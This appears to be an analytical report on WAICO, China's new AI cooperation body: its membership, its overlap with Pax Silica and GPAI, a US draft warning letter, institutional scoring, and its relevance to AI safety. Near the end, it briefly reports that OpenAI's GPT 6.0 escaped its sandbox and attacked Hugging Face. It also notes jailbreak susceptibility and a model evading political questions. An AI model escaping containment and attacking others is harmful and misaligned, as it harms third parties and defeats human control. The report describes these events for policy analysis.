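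Reuters wrote that the letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. One of them is the United States, so at most 34 foreign governments would receive it. Some of these governments don't belong to Pax Silica and haven't signed its declaration. The sentence about duplicative initiatives concerns that declaration, so for them the letter would be a warning about the consequences of joining later.

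It is also doubtful whether WAICO meets the drafters' own description. Pax Silica organizes mines, factories and shipping, while WAICO's priorities are training, matching buyers with sellers, and supporting the UN's development goals, so the two duplicate little of each other's work. Their expectations could conflict over export controls, which Pax Silica wants its members to coordinate and which are hard to reconcile with WAICO's aim of a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI. A country that belongs to both could not meet both sets of expectations if Washington asked it to restrict sales to China.

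The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't determine when the State Department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The Next Web wrote later in August that the letter was still unsent. There seems to be no public report since then that Washington sent it, although it could have done so privately. China's embassy in Washington said it opposed politicizing trade and technology, which it said would only stifle progress in AI.

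Kazakhstan prompted the alarm when it joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement less than three weeks later. At the summit, the State Department had celebrated it as Pax Silica's first member from Central Asia. In mid-August Reuters knew of no other country that had joined both. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, may also have joined both. It was not among WAICO's first 37 signatories, but at least one later public list includes it as a member, so it may be the unnamed 38th. More countries may have signed both the WAICO agreement and the AI Opportunity Statement, but the Japanese ministry's copy of the statement doesn't name the signatories.

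The threat of exclusion is weakest against Kazakhstan itself. The country has large reserves of the minerals that Pax Silica exists to secure, and China used its near-monopoly over them as leverage in the tariff war that began in 2025. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose a supplier and push the country toward Beijing. A government with no minerals to offer would have to take the letter more seriously. Kazakhstan's embassy did not respond to Reuters.

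### Governments that stayed out

About 130 of the UN's 193 members have joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. Most of them probably haven't decided or don't consider either grouping urgent. The governments discussed here have explained their AI policies or their membership in Pax Silica, but there is no record of any of them saying why it did not sign the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

At the UN dialogue, the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had joined Pax Silica two weeks earlier, but it has not fully aligned itself with Washington. In June the American government abruptly cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and later reversed the decision. Simanjuntak reports that European leaders cited the episode as a reason to depend less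 on American models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes a difficult balance for America's partners between its vision and their own technological sovereignty. None of WAICO's three European signatories belongs to the EU, though two of them, Serbia and Georgia, are candidates.

The United Kingdom and Japan were both founders of Pax Silica. Japan says it takes part for economic security and for cooperation among "like-minded countries" to strengthen AI supply chains, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). These reasons make Japanese membership of a Chinese-led body unlikely in the near future, but they are only indirectly reasons to avoid one.

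India is the most notable absentee because it belongs to BRICS and often claims to speak for the Global South. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India joined Pax Silica in New Delhi in February 2026, during the summit where Kratsios spoke. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, India asked Washington for assurances that this would not happen again. India's rivalry with China may explain its absence, though that is a guess. Its reaction in June shows that it also has doubts about relying on the United States.

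Singapore had not signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, and it has tried to avoid choosing between China and the United States. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) specified that the Pax Silica declaration was non-binding. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a Singapore research institute, 66.3 percent of Singaporean respondents said they would pick China over the United States if forced to choose, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier. In the Philippines, the only other Southeast Asian member of Pax Silica, 76.8 percent would pick the United States. Simanjuntak thinks Singapore signed the declaration because it was an easy way to balance its trade with China against its military ties with America. The same reasoning would explain membership in WAICO, if Singapore has joined since July, though the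 draft letter would make it harder to belong to both.

Thailand's prime minister spoke at WAIC 2026, but Thailand was not among the 37 countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. It has not joined Pax Silica either. It can still sign the WAICO agreement, which is open to any state. Brunei and Vietnam also did not sign at the July ceremony, but both signed two weeks later.

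## Does WAICO rival existing institutions, and does it bear on AI safety?

The day after the signing, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian how WAICO relates to the UN's own AI platforms. Lin replied that China was committed to advancing global AI governance "under the UN framework" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). His answer did not define WAICO's place in that framework. Ma Zhaoxu had said more clearly a year earlier that WAICO would complement the UN's work. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from the research center launched at WAIC 2025, divides the roles similarly, with the UN as the principal channel and WAICO as a platform for the Global South.

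The founding agreement only partly fits this account. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through it article by article. Article 3 gives WAICO six functions, including "convergence" with the UN process and cooperation with other international organizations. But WAICO is also supposed to align its members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. "Convergence" could mean that members draft a standard and bring it to the UN for discussion, which would help the UN, or that they adopt it first and then defend it there as a finished product, which would compete with the UN.

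WAICO and the UN already overlap in capacity building. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and said that more than 20 states had nominated centers for a UN-supported training network. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) point out in the Asia Society collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that this closely matches WAICO's agenda. Duplication does less harm here than in rule-making, because a ministry can send staff on two courses but can't follow two incompatible standards. Still, it fits poorly with a July 2025 declaration in which, as Yao recalls, BRICS leaders rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN at its center. Seven of the ten BRICS countries have since signed the WAICO agreement.

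Magliveras thinks the UN has left room for WAICO, because the UN's current AI initiatives can't produce binding law and nobody there is discussing a treaty. If WAICO adopted binding principles, he argues, the UN could hardly ignore them. That is possible, but none of the provisions he describes gives WAICO's Council the power to bind members on AI policy.

### A map of fifteen institutions

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure the new body's place among AI governance instruments and institutions, coding fifteen of them from public documents. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which might incline them to find a Chinese initiative important. But they published every score, so readers can check for favoritism.

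For each document, they rated the emphasis on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the ratings into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO, coded from China's statements about it, scored +2.0, the same as a BRICS statement on AI. The UN's dialogue and scientific panel scored 0, GPAI −1.0 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. The authors then plotted orientation against openness of membership, and only WAICO and China's 2023 Initiative combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. They concluded that WAICO would fill a position that no existing organization holds.

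The formula makes that corner look emptier than it may be. It adds three terms and subtracts two, so scores can range from −2 to +3, and a document with full marks on all five principles would score +1.0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has that score, along with universal membership and the top rating for development. It falls half a point short of the 2023 Initiative, the smallest difference the coding allows, and the authors haven't yet tested whether independent coders would give the same ratings. They defend leaving out the International Telecommunication Union, which has worked on the digital divide for years, on the grounds that it is a technical agency inside the UN system and not a general AI organization. That is a fair distinction, but it limits their claim to general AI organizations.

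Because the formula subtracts safety, a body that took both development and safety seriously would get the same score as one that ignored both. WAICO's +2.0 is therefore no evidence that it neglects safety. The signed agreement includes sovereignty, development and openness, and one of its four purposes is to address AI risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. With full marks for those three themes and safety, and none for rights, it would also score +2.0 (3 − 1). A coder who gave half a point for rights because of the word "ethical" would arrive at +1.5.

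### Rescoring the organization

Guey and colleagues also gave each body up to five points for its formal structure, one each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a clear definition of membership. WAICO got 1 out of 5, tying for last place. They called this a finding in its own right, because the body with the most distinctive position had the least developed means of acting on it.

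Based on Magliveras's account, the signed agreement changes the result. The third column below gives a point for anything the agreement provides for, and the fourth gives a point only for what was in use by early November 2026.

| Component | Provision in the agreement | On paper | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | A signed text with purposes, functions and organs | 1 | 1 |
| Secretariat | One of two organs, alongside the Council | 1 | 0 |
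| Budget | Annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union | 1 | 0 |
| Voting rules | Consensus, or failing that a two-thirds majority | 1 | 0 |
| Membership | Open to all states, subject to Council approval | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 1 |

The zeros are a judgment. China had ratified the agreement by then, but Xinhua reported on 9 November that its Foreign Ministry was still talking about advancing preparations for the organization. The score of 5 would put WAICO level with the EU AI Act and above GPAI, which got 4 despite having had a working secretariat for years. So the measure captures how complete a design is, which a government can settle quickly by signing an agreement, and is little guide to whether the organization will function in Shanghai.

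### Three predictions

The authors made three predictions so that later readers could test their interpretation.

They expected WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and so far they have been right. None of the first 37 signatories belongs to the OECD, and 34 are in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, if Russia counts as Asian. A few, such as Oman and Brunei, are fairly rich, but they don't build leading AI models.

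The second prediction was that the founding text would set no political or values-based condition for joining. According to Magliveras, it sets none, and Article 10 contains no criteria at all. But the Council must approve each application, so members could turn a country away without citing a principle.

The third prediction was that WAICO would overlap little with GPAI. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in both bodies. All three were among GPAI's 29 members, counting the European Union, after its November 2022 summit. GPAI's later merger with the OECD's AI work adds no names to the overlap, since no OECD country had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. Singapore would be a fourth if it proves to be WAICO's unnamed 38th signatory. Malaysia, which signed in Shanghai, has also appeared on lists of countries invited to join GPAI.

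Three of the 37 countries that joined WAICO (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) were also GPAI members. That is fewer than chance would predict. GPAI's 28 member states were about a seventh of the world's countries, so 37 countries drawn at random would include about five of them. With the rest of the OECD added, the expected number rises to about eight, and the actual overlap is again lower. Still, all three countries had accepted GPAI's commitment to democratic values before joining WAICO, which asks for no such commitment. They apparently didn't see the two as opposing camps.

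All three predictions have more or less come true, but they were fairly safe, because China had already promised open membership and courted the Global South. Someone who thought WAICO was a Chinese influence operation, or an empty shell, would have predicted the same members. Guey and colleagues favor a third reading, "a caucus with an address", in which developing countries use WAICO to agree on a common position and then take it to larger forums.

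### Rival, partner or container

Nature argued for engagement in a 2025 editorial titled "China is leading the world on AI governance: other countries must engage". Guey and colleagues cite the editorial among works that also raise the questions of who will pay for WAICO, who will make its decisions, and how a body open to everyone can make effective rules. A government might join early because these questions are still open, but it could equally wait because joining early would lend its name to answers it may not like.

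Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the Asia Society collection, thinks China intends WAICO to compete with existing institutions, but that its work complements theirs. So he recommends engagement short of membership, such as observer status, technical work on evaluation standards, and links between WAICO's programs and the proposed UN fund. He argues that a boycott would leave the issue of AI capacity in the Global South to China just after the UN had recognized it as a priority. His advice depends on observers having some influence on the drafting, and nobody can yet judge whether they will.

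Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is more concerned with the UN itself. Magliveras cites Basu's essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (May 2026) as suggesting that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. This is plausible, since 38 governments are a fifth of the General Assembly. But China got its capacity-building resolution through the Assembly by consensus in 2024, before WAICO existed. WAICO would add a permanent staff and regular meetings at which members could prepare a position. They may not agree on one, since Kazakhstan, for instance, also belongs to Pax Silica.

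In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting standards and building networks, and that these activities gradually shape what counts as good practice. WAICO could therefore matter without replacing any existing body, if its members learned Chinese approaches there and promoted them elsewhere. Caster believes those approaches amount to "deference to state control of information" and sideline human rights law. He also acknowledges that China's bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than impact.

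WAICO's functions include harmonizing technical standards, and a standard for "safe" AI could bring political censorship with it. A small country that wanted only a reliable chatbot might not notice. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by two research organizations, which found that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the Communist Party's account of events as a security risk. HRIC also asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to evaluate Xi Jinping and the Party and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model avoided the questions and suggested another topic, but it gave a direct and detailed assessment of Donald Trump.

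The test consisted of only a handful of questions to one model. Models from outside China hold back too. HRIC describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten leading models, some from outside China, refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14 percent of those involving more permissive ones. Caster distrusts the principle that each state chooses its own rules, but under that principle Brazil doesn't have to copy China's. It also gives a Brazilian delegate little ground to object when another member uses a WAICO project for censorship.

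In her contribution, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS doubts that WAICO is primarily about norms and calls it mostly "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs bilaterally. She thinks norms may still spread, but more through infrastructure and Chinese models than through documents. Her description fits the evidence best so far. Xi made his July pledges in China's name, and in November the Foreign Ministry again promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua.

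Unlike bilateral deals, WAICO gives its members a vote. The Council can decide only if two-thirds of all members attend. If consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. If all 38 members vote, a proposal needs 26 votes, so any 13 members could block it. That is the number of African states that have signed. Magliveras mentions no veto for China.

The balance could be different at the start, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, and if both voted, both would have to agree. (Two-thirds of two rounds up to two, though Magliveras says one vote would be enough.) China and a couple of close partners could therefore adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had joined. Later members could change them only with a two-thirds majority.

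### What WAICO could do about dangerous AI

Addressing AI risks is one of WAICO's four purposes, but none of the six functions that Magliveras lists is specifically about safety. The closest is to align governance rules and technical standards and share best practices. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and military planning systems.

An organization that wanted to stop a dangerous model would need access to it before release, an agreed threshold for danger, and a way to make the developer stop. Nothing in the published accounts of the agreement indicates that WAICO has any of these. The Council could set up a working group on testing, and its members could agree on thresholds there. Access would still depend on the government of the developer's country. Among the signatories, that mostly means China, and Chinese evaluators may not have such access.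 In the Asia Society collection, Paul Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator of advanced models, but finds little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The absence of the United States limits WAICO more than any gap in its text, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are outside its reach. Soon after WAIC 2026, OpenAI's GPT 6.0 escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. WAICO would have had no right to ask OpenAI what happened. American absence also weakens the case for strict rules among members. A Council limit on advanced models would restrain Chinese developers but not their American competitors, so Beijing would have good reason to oppose it.

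WAICO could still help make the models its members use safer. Many of these will be Chinese and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. A developer can't recall such a model after release, so testing is most useful beforehand. Blablová notes in the CEIAS collection that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing. It wouldn't need inspectors. If several dozen governments bought only systems that had passed a common test, developers would have a commercial reason to pass it. But China, the supplier with the most to lose from a demanding test, would also be WAICO's host and probably its largest funder. WAICO is also allowed to accept money from companies, provided the Council approves and the money doesn't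 distort its purposes.

Whether WAICO bears on AI safety depends largely on what Chinese officials mean by safety. Graylin's unnamed contacts close to the regulators told him that it mainly means security and control of information. He reports that the leading Chinese labs treat safety as compliance, and that few of them prioritize the risk that AI could escape human control. He concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress, but that cooperation against the misuse of AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. Several contacts also brought up, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly tied to the UN.

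Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and described a growing network of Chinese institutes that test advanced models. One of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, studies catastrophic and existential risks. The two accounts can be reconciled because Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing researchers, who can design tests but depend on regulators to make them mandatory.

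If Graylin is right, WAICO could more easily take up misuse than loss of control. A shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a common form for reporting them would fit its existing function of sharing best practices. He heard a similar proposal at a session on cooperation over advanced AI, where the precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under that agreement, the American and Soviet navies followed common procedures without trusting each other. It was a deal between two rivals, however, and Triolo likewise expected Washington and Beijing to discuss guardrails for frontier models directly, in September. The two governments could do so without WAICO's other 37 signatories, but the countries that import the models would then have no say in what the tests measure.
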